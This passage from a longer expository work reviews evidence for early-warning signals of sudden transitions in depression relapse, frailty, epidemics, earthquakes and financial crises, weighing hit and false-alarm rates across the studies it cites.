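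The detrending method may explain why variance failed as a warning signal. Curtiss and colleagues replaced each day's score with its difference from the previous day's. In the standard model of recovery under white noise, a fall in the recovery rate from 1 to 0.2 a day multiplies the variance of the scores by five but raises the variance of the day-to-day differences by only 43 per cent. Noise could easily have hidden a real rise.

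The most thorough tests come from TRANS-ID, a Dutch project that recruited people likely to go through a transition. One part followed formerly depressed people who were stopping antidepressants. They answered five prompts a day for four months and filled in a weekly symptom questionnaire for six months. In *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025) analysed 37 of them, with an average of 524 readings each. Rising autocorrelation or variance preceded about 33 per cent of recurrences. People who relapsed had more than three times as many significant signals as those who stayed well. Upward trends in variance were more common among those who relapsed, but upward trends in autocorrelation were not, the reverse of what Curtiss and colleagues found.

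Three other TRANS-ID analyses allow a direct comparison of hits and false alarms. Helmich, Smit and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Impending Symptom Transitions Using Early-Warning Signals*, studied 41 people who were starting therapy and whose transitions were improvements. *Risk Ahead* used movement sensors on 25 people stopping antidepressants. Smit and Snippe (2022), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, tracked the average answer to a single item, "I feel restless", instead of slowing down, in 41 people who were also stopping antidepressants.

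| Signal | Present in people with a transition | Present in people without one |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation rising in at least one mood measure | 89% | 62.5% |
| Variance of mood rising | About 11% | About 12% |
| At least one sign of slowing in movement | 50% | 22% |
| Average activity falling | 37.5% | 44% |
| Average restlessness rising | 68% | 26% |

In the first row, a signal in any of several measures counted as a warning. The percentages fit 9 people with a transition and 32 without, so this rule would have flagged 28 people, of whom 8 improved suddenly and 20 did not. In the movement data, signs of slowing did better than the average level of activity, as the theory suggests they should. But with 16 people in one group and 9 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

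Restlessness gave the best warning of relapse. For each person, Smit and Snippe took the first 28 days as a baseline and then tracked a running average in which each new day counted for a tenth. An alarm went off when this average rose above that person's limit. This happened in 15 of the 22 people who relapsed, and in ten of them at least a month ahead. Smit and Snippe chose restlessness because two people in a small pilot study had noticed feeling restless before they relapsed. They published their analysis plan beforehand, so they did not choose it because it happened to work in these data.

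Restlessness is also an early symptom of depression, so a rise in it may mean that the relapse has already begun. Whether the alarm predicts a relapse or detects one matters little to a patient if it comes a month early. False alarms matter more. Smit and Snippe set the limit so that a stable person would have one about every 318 days, which implies that about a quarter of stable people would have one during the three months of monitoring, and 5 of 19 did. At that rate, about two-thirds of stable people would have a false alarm within a year.

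Even an occasional questionnaire can give some warning of relapse. *A Brief Clinical Tool to Estimate Individual Patients' Risk of Depressive Relapse* describes a list of 12 symptoms chosen from a standard checklist. Patients had at least one of these symptoms in about 81 per cent of assessments in the six months before a relapse, and in about 49 per cent of other assessments. Relapse followed only 5.8 per cent of assessments with none of the symptoms. The list produces many false alarms, but it takes patients much less effort than answering 600 prompts.

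### Sensors instead of questions

Phones and wristbands could remove the need for the prompts. *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse* (Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2025) followed 29 people with bipolar disorder for a year. Phones recorded movement, calls and screen use, and participants reported their sleep. A psychologist interviewed each person every two weeks, so the study could date the start of episodes far more precisely than most earlier work. Participants had 30 depressive and 20 manic or hypomanic (mildly manic) episodes.

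Several measures differed between ordinary days and the two weeks before an episode, but none robustly, and even the best fell short of the standard for clinical usefulness that the researchers had set in advance. Each autocorrelation estimate used at most 14 daily values. If the true autocorrelation is 0.4, the standard error is about 0.25, so a moderate change would have been very hard to detect.

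Daily rhythms are an alternative signal. HealthDay's *Smartwatches may soon predict a depression relapse* (2026) reports on a Canadian study of 93 adults who had recovered from depression and wore activity trackers for up to two years. The study linked disturbed rhythms to relapse weeks or months later. In *Risk Ahead*, however, the rhythm-based indicators gave a warning in 25 per cent of people who relapsed and 44 per cent of those who did not. *Risk Ahead* was a much smaller and shorter study, so the Canadian result probably deserves more weight, but that result doesn't concern slowing down.

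Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues conclude that there is little support for using the signals in clinical psychology. Several of them ran the TRANS-ID studies, so they are unlikely to be biased against the approach. They want real-time predictions of whether and when a particular person will change. *Building an Early Warning System for Depression* describes a larger project, WARN-D, that is testing slowing down as a warning sign, along with any other patterns that machine-learning models find in the same data.

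### Frailty and sudden deterioration

Doctors caring for frail older people already use a crude version of the recovery experiment. A person's blood pressure drops when they stand up, and a doctor can time how long it takes to recover. In 2014 Joep Lagro and co-workers reported that patients at a falls clinic whose blood pressure recovered poorly after standing were more likely to die in the following years. Marcel Olde Rikkert, a geriatrician on the team, and others later argued that slow recovery might be a general sign of risk in chronic disease.

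Fluctuations can be used instead of a test of this kind. In a 2017 study by Sanne Gijzel, Olde Rikkert and co-workers, 22 older people rated their own health every day for 100 days. Frailer participants' ratings tended to vary more. Like the 2014 depression study, both of these results compare different people. They may help a surgeon decide who is fit for an operation, but they don't show that recovery slows in the days before a particular patient collapses.

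Dynamic network biomarkers apply a similar idea to molecules. Luonan Chen and co-workers proposed in 2012 that a small group of genes or proteins begins to fluctuate strongly just before a disease suddenly worsens. Members of the group also become more correlated with one another and less correlated with other molecules. The method multiplies the group's average standard deviation by its average internal correlation, then divides by its average correlation with molecules outside the group. A sharp peak in the result is the warning. The researchers found such a group in mice that had breathed a toxic gas.

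The analyst has to find the group first, but some group will almost always look tightly linked by chance. Twenty thousand genes form about 200 million pairs. With six samples at each point in time, about 1.4 per cent of unrelated pairs, or nearly three million, will have a correlation stronger than 0.9. A convincing test would choose the list of molecules using one set of patients and then apply it unchanged to others, including many who recover.

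Hospital deterioration scores have had that sort of test. The National Early Warning Score, used across Britain, gives points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, and adds points if the patient needs extra oxygen. In 2013 Gary Smith and colleagues tested it on almost 200,000 sets of observations from one hospital. Its AUC for death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care within 24 hours was 0.87. The score uses the levels of these signs and does not measure slowing down. It works partly because many patients are already visibly ill a day before the crisis, so its lead time is short. Measures of recovery would be most useful earlier, while the vital signs still look normal, but the group comparisons in frail people are weak evidence of how well they would work at that stage.

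### Why an epidemic has a threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Every chain of infection dies out if R is below 1, but the disease can spread by itself if R is above 1. Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021) explain in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* that R = 1 is a transcritical bifurcation, at which the disease-free state becomes unstable and a state with lasting infection becomes stable.

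Suppose infected people recover at a rate γ and a few cases keep arriving from abroad at a rate ε. While most people are still susceptible, the number infected, I, changes on average according to dI/dt = ε − γ(1 − R)I. The recovery rate of the system is therefore γ(1 − R), which falls to zero at R = 1. In everyday terms, an imported case leads to R further cases, then R², and so on, so its effects last longer and longer as R rises. With an infectious period of ten days, the formulas give these values:

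| R | Recovery time | Average number infected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 days | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) |
| 0.8 | 50 days | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 0.9 | 100 days | 5 times | 25 times |
| 0.95 | 200 days | 10 times | 100 times |

The variance rises faster here than near a fold, because more infections also mean more chance events. But the average number of infections rises too, so a health agency that only counts cases will see some of the same warning. The transition is also gradual. In the simplest model where people can catch the disease again, an R of 1.1 eventually leaves about 9 per cent of the population infected, and that share falls to zero as R falls to 1.

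A disease nearing elimination approaches the same threshold from the other side, so the signals might also help a government judge when to end a vaccination campaign. Southall and colleagues found conflicting results about which indicators rise, even among studies of similar diseases. For example, whether an indicator rises or falls can depend on whether the data record new cases or everyone currently infected. Most of the work they reviewed used simulated data. Exceptions include a study of malaria's return to Kericho, Kenya, where several indicators rose, and one that reported a rise in a dynamic network marker before influenza outbreaks.

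### Europe's second wave

In 2020 dozens of countries went through the same transition within months of one another, and daily data were available. In *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) tested ten indicators in 27 European countries. They estimated R for each country from reported cases and examined the period from R's lowest point after the first wave to its peak in the second. They removed the trend with a four-day average, calculated the indicators in 15-day windows, and compared each indicator's Kendall's τ with values from 500 artificial series.

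Of the 270 trends, 22 were significant rises and 61 were significant falls. In 11 countries no indicator rose significantly. Germany had one rise and six falls. Other window lengths gave much the same results.

The main reason is that cases had not yet settled near equilibrium after the first wave. Equilibrium here means a low, steady number sustained by infections from abroad. Germany's R never fell below about 0.77. At that value, the simple equation above gives a recovery time of 43 days, so cases would still have been well above equilibrium after six weeks. The median country went from its lowest R to its highest in only 42 days. Case numbers were still falling from the first peak when R began to climb, and because smaller numbers fluctuate less, the variance fell too.

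Dablander and colleagues confirmed this explanation in simulations of a million people. After a first outbreak, they held R at 0.5 and then raised it to 1. Most indicators rose as they should when R stayed at 0.5 for 200 days, but many performed poorly when it stayed there for only 25 days and then rose quickly. This is probably part of the reason the warmed *Daphnia* epidemic gave no clear signal.

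A fall in the indicators is not a warning by itself, because they also fell in simulations without a second wave. The mean and variance fell less when a second wave was coming, so they still had a high AUC. To use that difference, an agency would need to know how fast they would have fallen without one, but it can observe only one course of the epidemic in each country. In the realistic simulations, the standard test detected almost none of the approaching waves, because it checks for a rise compared with artificial series that have no trend.

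The result doesn't rule out the method for a disease that approaches its threshold over years, as measles might if vaccination slowly declined. Other researchers have reported success with COVID-19. Southall and colleagues list a study by O'Brien and Clements in which variance and a combination of indicators rose before new waves. Changes in testing complicate all of this work, since a country that tests more people will find more cases even if R stays the same.

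Unlike lake managers, epidemiologists can estimate the control parameter itself, R. Dablander and colleagues suggest that estimating R and forecasting when it will pass 1 may be as easy as using early-warning signals, and more reliable. Even a perfect forecast of that moment would leave a government with a hard decision, because cases can take weeks or months to surge after R passes 1, and in several European countries R hovered around 1 or fell back.

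## Has any earthquake precursor proved reliable?

No precursor has allowed seismologists to reliably predict the time, place and size of an individual earthquake. Foreshocks come closest, since earthquakes make further earthquakes more likely, but nobody can tell a foreshock from any other small earthquake until the larger one happens. Several governments therefore use probabilistic forecasts. After a moderate earthquake, the probability of a destructive one can rise a hundredfold and still be well below 1 per cent.

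*Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997) defines a prediction as a statement of the time, place and magnitude of a future earthquake within stated limits. The paper adds that a method would need narrow limits, few false alarms and few misses to justify the cost of acting on its predictions. A single earthquake can show that a prediction was wrong, but checking a forecast that gives a 1 per cent chance of an earthquake takes hundreds of similar forecasts, because the forecast is compatible with an earthquake either happening or not.

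### One success and many surprises

China started a huge monitoring programme after destructive earthquakes at Xingtai in 1966. On the evening of 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake destroyed or seriously damaged almost 90 per cent of the buildings in Haicheng, a city of 90,000 people. According to the US Geological Survey's *earthquake research china*, 100,000 casualties would not have been surprising, but a massive evacuation had taken place that day. Adams's *The First Successfully Predicted Major Earthquake* describes a visit seven and a half months later. Chinese scientists had apparently used past earthquakes for the long-term prediction, ground deformation for the medium-term one and foreshocks for the final warning.

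Early reports claimed very few deaths, but Geller and colleagues cite an official Chinese publication from 1988 that gives 1,328 deaths and 16,980 injuries. They add that belief in prediction was a test of political loyalty during the Cultural Revolution, and that people may have left their homes anyway because they had felt many small earthquakes over the previous day. In 2006 Kelin Wang and co-workers reconstructed the events from declassified documents and interviews. They judged the prediction legitimate, according to *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006) on the geology blog Highly Allochthonous. They also found that foreshocks had been the most important sign and that a county government had issued the specific evacuation order.

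On 28 July 1976, less than 18 months after the Haicheng earthquake, an earthquake at Tangshan killed at least 240,000 people. Nobody had issued a warning, and no comparable burst of foreshocks had occurred. The Haicheng warning therefore probably owed more to an unusually clear foreshock sequence than to a method that works elsewhere.

The Parkfield experiment in California was a fairer test because the prediction came first. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck this stretch of the San Andreas Fault in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh predicted another around 1988, almost certainly before 1993, although the intervals had ranged from 12 to 32 years and were weak support for such a narrow window. Researchers installed instruments throughout the area. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, with the predicted location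 and size but more than a decade late, and the instruments recorded no clear precursor. A larger earthquake might have a larger precursor, so this result doesn't rule out detectable precursors elsewhere. But Parkfield had some of the best instruments in the world in the right place, and few other faults will be monitored as well.

Long-term predictions also missed many earthquakes. Geller and colleagues list damaging ones at Loma Prieta in 1989, Landers in 1992, Northridge in 1994 and Kobe in 1995, all on faults for which nobody had issued such a prediction.

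In Greece, Panayiotis Varotsos and two co-inventors of a prediction method called VAN, after their initials, claimed that electrical signals in the ground preceded earthquakes. *Geophysical Research Letters* devoted a special issue to the dispute in 1996. Geller and colleagues report that some of the signals came from industry, and that the claims were never precise enough to test objectively. When a prediction is vague about time, place or size, it is hard to rule out that it came true by luck. For example, if earthquakes of the right size strike an area once every 40 days on average, someone who predicts one within the next 20 days, at a moment chosen at random, will be right 39 per cent of the time.

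A similar problem arose in California, where researchers had reported an increase in magnetic pulses before an earthquake. *Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor* found no such increase before another earthquake in the same area in 2010. Pulses were most common at the busiest hours of the day, which suggests that people caused them.

Small earthquakes had shaken the area around L'Aquila in central Italy for months before a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people on 6 April 2009. Live Science's *Earthquake Predictions Remain Faulty at Best* discusses Gioacchino Giuliani, who claimed to have predicted the earthquake from radon emissions. He had reportedly expected one about a week earlier near Sulmona, about 50 kilometres away, so acting on his warning could have meant evacuating the wrong town. Officials had reassured the public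 before the earthquake. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and an appeal court cleared the scientists two years later.

Geller and colleagues describe an attempt by researchers who supported earthquake prediction to set common standards for precursors. The group invited nominations and asked for a precise definition of the anomaly, detection at more than one station, and full disclosure of failures as well as successes. None of the 31 nominations fully met the criteria. Kagan (1997), in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?*, also found no precursor with rigorous statistical support and concluded that random noise could explain the reported cases.

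### Is the crust always close to failure?

Geller and colleagues explain this record with a theory called self-organised criticality. The usual illustration is a pile of sand onto which grains fall one at a time. The slope steepens until avalanches begin. Avalanches then remove about as much sand as arrives, so the pile stays close to its steepest possible slope. The next grain may move nothing or set off an avalanche of almost any size.

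Earthquake sizes follow the kind of distribution such a pile produces. According to the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude, so about one in 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more reaches magnitude 7. On this theory, the other 9,999 began in much the same way but stopped because of the detailed pattern of stress and strength in a large volume of rock. Nobody can measure that pattern at depth, and no quantitative theory exists for turning the measurements into a prediction.

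In an opinion piece for the Seismological Society of America (1997), Robert Geller described the Earth as "always teetering on the edge of instability". This is a serious problem for the early-warning signals derived earlier, which come from a system that starts far from its threshold and slowly approaches it. If the crust is always close to its threshold, large fluctuations and slow recovery may be its normal condition and would not distinguish the week before a large earthquake from any other.

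However, a distribution of sizes is only indirect evidence, since other processes can produce the same one. It also describes whole regions better than single faults. A fault that has just slipped has released stress and needs time to rebuild it, so how close it is to failure may vary over time. But Parkfield showed that knowing this gives little help in predicting when a fault will slip.

Wyss, in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, expected at least some earthquakes to prove predictable, and compared Geller and colleagues to the experts who told Columbus that nobody could reach India by sailing west. But Geller and colleagues had left open whether prediction was impossible or merely very difficult. They thought the distinction made no practical difference, because after more than a century of failures, success was too unlikely to justify spending heavily on the search.

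### Evidence that some earthquakes have a beginning

Laboratory experiments give the best reason to keep looking. When researchers load an artificial fault until it fails, slow slip speeds up before the rupture. Bletery and Nocquet (2024) report in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* that experiments and computer models consistently show this. The acceleration typically lasts about a microsecond, too short to be a useful warning, but it could last much longer on a real fault, where the rock is far less uniform.

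Real faults can also slip slowly for days or weeks without shaking the ground, and some large earthquakes have followed such episodes. But most slow slip ends without a large earthquake, and many large earthquakes have no known slow slip before them. Foreshocks pose the same difficulty because no known feature distinguishes them from ordinary earthquakes (Owen 2023, *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*). A large foreshock struck 51 hours before the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, yet the main earthquake came as a surprise.

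*Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) reports that patterns found in seismic noise before laboratory earthquakes sometimes also appear before real ones, including Tohoku and the 2010 Maule earthquake in Chile. The researchers chose earthquakes that had already happened, and they smoothed the data for Tohoku and Maule more heavily to make the patterns clearer. Such choices make chance patterns easier to find, and the researchers do not claim to have a signal ready for prediction.

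A weak sign could still contribute to a forecast. *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013) suggests that locating slow slip could help raise the estimated probability of a large earthquake.

### Two hours before large earthquakes?

In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that faults seemed to start slipping about two hours before large earthquakes. Because the movement was too small to see in individual records, the researchers combined 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

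For each station, they calculated how the ground would move if the fault began to slip where the earthquake later started, in the direction it later slipped. They compared this with the observed movement using a dot product, which is positive when two movements point roughly the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. They gave noisier stations less weight and added up the results at five-minute intervals.

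The total fluctuated for 46 hours and then climbed. After smoothing, its final value was 1.82 times the highest earlier one. Bletery and Nocquet repeated the calculation at 100,000 random times and found a ratio that high in only 0.3 per cent of them. In 0.03 per cent, there was also an unbroken rise of the same length.

Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon reanalysed the data, which Bletery and Nocquet had made public. Bradley and Hubbard suspected common-mode noise, meaning errors that affect many stations in a network at once. Possible sources include small errors in the estimated satellite orbits and delays as the signals pass through the atmosphere. When they removed the movement that stations shared, the rise disappeared.

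Noise of this kind should mostly cancel out across 90 unrelated earthquakes, but some were weighted far more heavily than others. The 2010 Baja California earthquake carried about 19 per cent of the total weight. Removing the three most heavily weighted earthquakes greatly weakened the rise.

In their 2024 paper, Bletery and Nocquet confirmed that the correction removes the signal, but argued that it might also remove real slip. When they added an artificial slip signal to real GPS noise, the correction removed that too. With noise from other periods, however, it usually made the artificial signal clearer, so it doesn't seem to hide real slip in most cases.

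They also found that the rise was strongest when they assumed the correct location for each earthquake, and that it weakened if they changed the direction of slip by more than 30 degrees. In another test, they shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded each earthquake, which should destroy a real slip signal but leave the shared noise in place. The shuffled data matched or exceeded the original ratio 6.5 per cent of the time, so the result misses the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. The median ratio after shuffling was still 1.23, and they accept that shared noise may explain a significant part of the rise.

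Adding newer earthquakes, which brought the number to 109, increased the ratio to 2.1. But the total now fell in the last few minutes, and Bletery and Nocquet no longer consider the length of the unbroken rise a good measure. The figure of 0.03 per cent had depended on that measure. They also withdrew their claim that an unusual oscillation had preceded the Tohoku earthquake.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) raise a further problem in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*. They applied the method to 24 satellite positioning stations (GNSS, which includes GPS) near the magnitude 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey in 2023. At first the result looked better than the original, with a ratio of 3.67, higher than at any of 192 comparison times. The signal was strongest at the earthquake's true starting point and survived the correction for shared noise.

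But the earthquake struck at 01:17 UTC, and the software had processed each day's data separately. Joining the two days introduced jumps at midnight, less than two hours before the earthquake. The two stations that most influenced the result both had these jumps. When Wang and colleagues processed the data continuously, the signal disappeared.

This error can affect only earthquakes that strike soon after midnight, so it doesn't explain the whole 2023 result. But it weakens the argument that a signal pointing to the right time and place must come from the fault, because a processing error had passed the same kinds of test.

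As of 2026, the two-hour signal remains unconfirmed, though analyses of independently processed GPS data and future earthquakes could still support it. Bletery writes on a research page, *precursory signal*, that the result cannot be used to predict earthquakes. The calculation requires knowing where each earthquake will start and how the fault will slip, and the signal appears only in an average over many earthquakes. Even if confirmed, the signal would be accelerating slip, which is the start of the earthquake itself, and would not show that critical slowing down came before the earthquake.

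### Forecasts from earlier earthquakes

The most successful forecasts make no attempt to detect an approaching threshold. The epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model treats earthquakes rather like infections, in that each one can cause others, which can cause more. Its expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

μ + Σ k exp[a(m − M)] g(t − s),

where μ is the background rate and the sum covers every past earthquake, with magnitude m and time s. M is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, k and a determine how many earthquakes each one triggers, and g makes its influence fade. The fading follows the Omori–Utsu law, under which aftershocks become less frequent roughly in proportion to the time elapsed, so there are about a tenth as many on day 10 as on day 1. Fuller versions also make triggered earthquakes more likely close to the original one.

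In the standard model, the magnitude of each new earthquake is a random draw from the Gutenberg–Richter distribution. A foreshock is then an earthquake that happens to trigger a larger one, which fits the view that small earthquakes contain no sign of what will follow.

The probability of a large earthquake can rise greatly and remain low. If a magnitude 4 earthquake has a 5 per cent chance of triggering another of at least magnitude 4 within a week, its chance of triggering one of at least magnitude 6 is about 0.05 per cent. If the usual chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake at that place is 0.0005 per cent a week, the probability has risen by a factor of 100, which is called the probability gain. A city that evacuated after every magnitude 4 earthquake would do so unnecessarily 1,999 times out of 2,000.

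An international commission set up after the L'Aquila earthquake reached a similar conclusion in 2011. The probability of a large earthquake can vary by several orders of magnitude, but it usually stays below 1 per cent a day. A probability that low rarely justifies an evacuation, though it may be a good reason to check emergency supplies or delay work in a damaged building.

### Testing forecasts before the earthquakes happen

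The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) runs prospective tests around the world. Researchers submit their models in advance, and the organisers set the area, period, magnitudes and scoring method beforehand. Nobody can adjust a model to fit a particular earthquake or leave out a miss, so the tests avoid the selection bias described earlier for lakes.

One common score is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. A model can't score well by giving high probabilities everywhere, because it loses points wherever no earthquake happens. Information gain is the average difference in score per earthquake between two models.

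*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports that ETAS has performed consistently well in CSEP experiments and that agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) reports that models based on the physics of stress seldom outperform ETAS in prospective tests.

Prospective tests take years, so researchers also test models on past records, giving each model only the data from before the forecast period. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) did this with monthly forecasts from 2000 to 2023. Letting the background earthquake rate vary by location generally improved ETAS. However, researchers may design their models already knowing what happened later in the record.

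Stockman and colleagues used Californian records to compare ETAS with five neural networks whose developers had claimed good results on earthquakes. None of the networks outperformed ETAS. The benchmark used for several of the earlier claims had left out the period of the Tohoku earthquake as an outlier. It had also alternated training and test periods, so some networks had trained on the aftermath of the earthquakes they were supposed to forecast.

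For three of the models, Stockman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each day and checked whether the actual number of earthquakes fell within the expected range. A perfect model would pass on about 95 per cent of days. ETAS passed on 88 to 96 per cent, depending on the catalogue, and the two neural networks passed on 0.5 to 88 per cent. All three performed poorly on the busiest days, which are the most dangerous.

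### What machine learning has added

Newer systems have narrowed the gap or moved ahead in particular tasks. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, gave a neural network both the output of ETAS and the recent earthquake record. The network forecast the timing of earthquakes in a 2016–2017 Italian sequence better than either ETAS or a purely neural model, provided the record included small earthquakes. It had no consistent advantage in forecasting their magnitudes. This fits the argument that a small earthquake doesn't indicate how large the next one will be, although the part of the network that forecast magnitudes didn't directly use the recent record.

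Zhu's QuakeGen uses a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators, to map likely aftershocks. Zhu trained it on 2,046 earthquake sequences and tested it on 80 from 2024 and 2025. Using records from before each main earthquake and the first 1.6 hours after it, QuakeGen forecast the aftershocks' locations better than the USGS's standard model. It often recovered the long, narrow shape of the broken fault, whereas the standard model spread the aftershocks in a circle. In southern California it matched versions of ETAS tuned to each area. But it forecast too few aftershocks for the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake, the largest in the test. The test used stored records, so it was not a registered forecast, and forecasting the locations of aftershocks doesn't help predict when a main earthquake will come.

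*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) shows how easily comparisons between forecasting models can mislead. Alim divided the mountains of Central Asia into large squares and forecast the weekly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5 in each. A neural network seemed to beat a simple linear model. Once the linear model, like the network, could give each square its own average, the network's remaining advantage was 3.4 per cent and not statistically significant. That advantage came from a single week in one square, out of 4,420 such cases, and the network was 0.7 per cent worse than the linear model when that case was excluded.

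Alim also found that a simple form of ETAS badly underestimated busy weeks. It forecast 0.72 cases of three or more earthquakes in a square in one week, but there were six. The model used a Poisson distribution, which treats earthquakes within a week as independent, although they tend to trigger one another. Adding one parameter for this clustering raised the forecast to 4.45. Alim then finalized the models using data up to 2023 and tested them on earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026. The Poisson forecasts failed again, while most of those that allowed for clustering passed.

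### Warnings after the rupture starts

Earthquake early-warning systems give people a few seconds' notice of shaking from an earthquake that has already begun. Instruments near the source detect the first waves, which travel at about 6 kilometres a second. The stronger waves follow at about 3.5 kilometres a second, and an electronic message travels far faster than either. If a system takes 8 seconds to detect the earthquake and send an alert, a town 25 kilometres away gets no warning before the strong shaking, but a town 100 kilometres away gets about 20 seconds, which is enough to take cover or begin to slow a train.

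Earthquake early-warning systems don't have to predict when an earthquake will start, but they still have to estimate how large it will become. In 2011 Japan's system sent a warning while the Tohoku rupture was still growing. Its first magnitude estimates were far too low, and it underestimated the shaking around Tokyo.

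## How well have warning systems for financial crises performed?

Rapid growth in debt and asset prices gives useful warning of banking crises, but about half or more of the warnings are false alarms, and they give only a rough idea of when a crisis will occur. There is much less evidence that markets recover more slowly from disturbances before a crash.

Most economists watch for imbalances such as rising debt, while researchers who look for critical slowing down study fluctuations in prices. For a lake, the first approach would be like measuring the phosphorus that enters it, and the second like studying fluctuations in the clarity of its water.

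### Signals before a currency crisis

In a currency crisis, a currency suddenly loses much of its value, or the central bank uses up much of its foreign reserves defending it. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed monitoring indicators such as exports and the real exchange rate, which adjusts a currency's value for price differences between countries. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses a threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.

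In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) explain that each threshold is a percentile of a country's own record. With a threshold of 80 for credit growth, for example, a signal appears whenever credit growth is in the top 20 per cent of that country's values. The percentile is the same in every country and is chosen to minimise the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of quiet months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one.

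The table gives results from a test Berg and Pattillo ran on 23 countries. Each entry is a total number of months across all the countries.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

An alarm went off in 52 of the 338 quiet months (15 per cent) and 31 of the 122 pre-crisis months (25 per cent), so the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.61. Random alarms would have a ratio of about 1.

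Dividing the overall odds of a crisis by this ratio gives the odds after an alarm. Here the overall odds are 122 to 338, or 0.36. Dividing by 0.61 gives odds of about 0.60, a probability of 37 per cent. If only 5 per cent of months came before a crisis, the same ratio would give a probability of 8 per cent.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee that an indicator catches many crises either. An indicator that signals before 10 per cent of crises and in 1 per cent of quiet periods has a ratio of 0.1. One that signals before 80 per cent of crises and in 20 per cent of quiet periods has a ratio of 0.25. A government that wants to avoid most crises would probably prefer the second, even though its ratio is worse.

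### The Asian crisis as a test

The crisis that spread from Thailand in 1997 allowed a fairer test than most because several models already existed. Berg and Pattillo examined how useful three of them would have been to a forecaster in late 1996. For the signals method, they used an index that gives more weight to indicators with lower noise-to-signal ratios, and converted it into a probability of crisis. An alarm in the table means a probability above 25 per cent.

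A crisis followed 37 per cent of the method's alarms and 24 per cent of the months without an alarm. This was better than guessing, but the method missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, it gave only six alarms, five of them correct, and missed 117 pre-crisis months. Berg and Pattillo found the advantage over guessing statistically significant, but their test treated the months as independent even though many belonged to the same few crises.

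The method had some success at ranking countries by how badly the crisis would hit them, with forecasts that explained 28 per cent of the variation in the actual rankings. But it did not clearly separate the countries that had a crisis from those that did not. Throughout 1996 it put the risk below 17 per cent in Thailand and Indonesia, which had crises, and in Argentina and Mexico, which did not. It put the risk above 30 per cent in Brazil and the Philippines, neither of which met its definition of a crisis in 1997.

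The other two models did worse. One of them, by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, had explained 69 per cent of the variation in how badly 20 countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of 1994. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to 1997, it explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the countries' rankings, and the best variant explained 5 per cent. The model had seven adjustable constants for 20 countries, so it could fit one crisis closely without capturing a general rule. Tornell obtained good results for 1997 with a slightly different version, but only after the crisis had happened.

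### Which countries suffered in 2008?

*Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) measured how badly the crisis hit 107 countries by combining changes in economic output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates. It then tested more than 60 possible causes, including house prices, bank regulation and foreign debt, using data from 2006 or earlier. Only a large earlier rise in share prices robustly predicted a severe crisis. An update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2011), again found few reliable indicators, although countries with current-account surpluses seemed better protected.

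This should have been easier than forecasting, since Rose and Spiegel already knew when the crisis had happened and which countries it had hit. However, their measure of severity was flawed. It ranked Japan as relatively unaffected, partly because the yen had risen, even though Japanese output fell sharply. They also left out financial links between countries. If a country's banks had invested heavily in American mortgages, its own house prices might have mattered much less.

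### The credit gap and bank buffers

Banking crises often follow years of heavy borrowing. The credit-to-GDP gap measures how far a country's private debt, as a percentage of its annual output, has risen above its long-term trend. If debt is 160 per cent of output and the trend is 148 per cent, the gap is 12 percentage points. The trend uses only past data, so regulators can calculate the gap in real time.

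*Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) tested the credit-to-GDP gap on up to 42 countries. The gap's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.81, depending on the forecast horizon. With a threshold of 9 percentage points, it gave a warning before 80 per cent of 30 crises. It was also above the threshold in about 21 per cent of quiet periods, which gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 26 per cent. Combining measures of debt with property prices lowered this ratio, in one case to 12 per cent.

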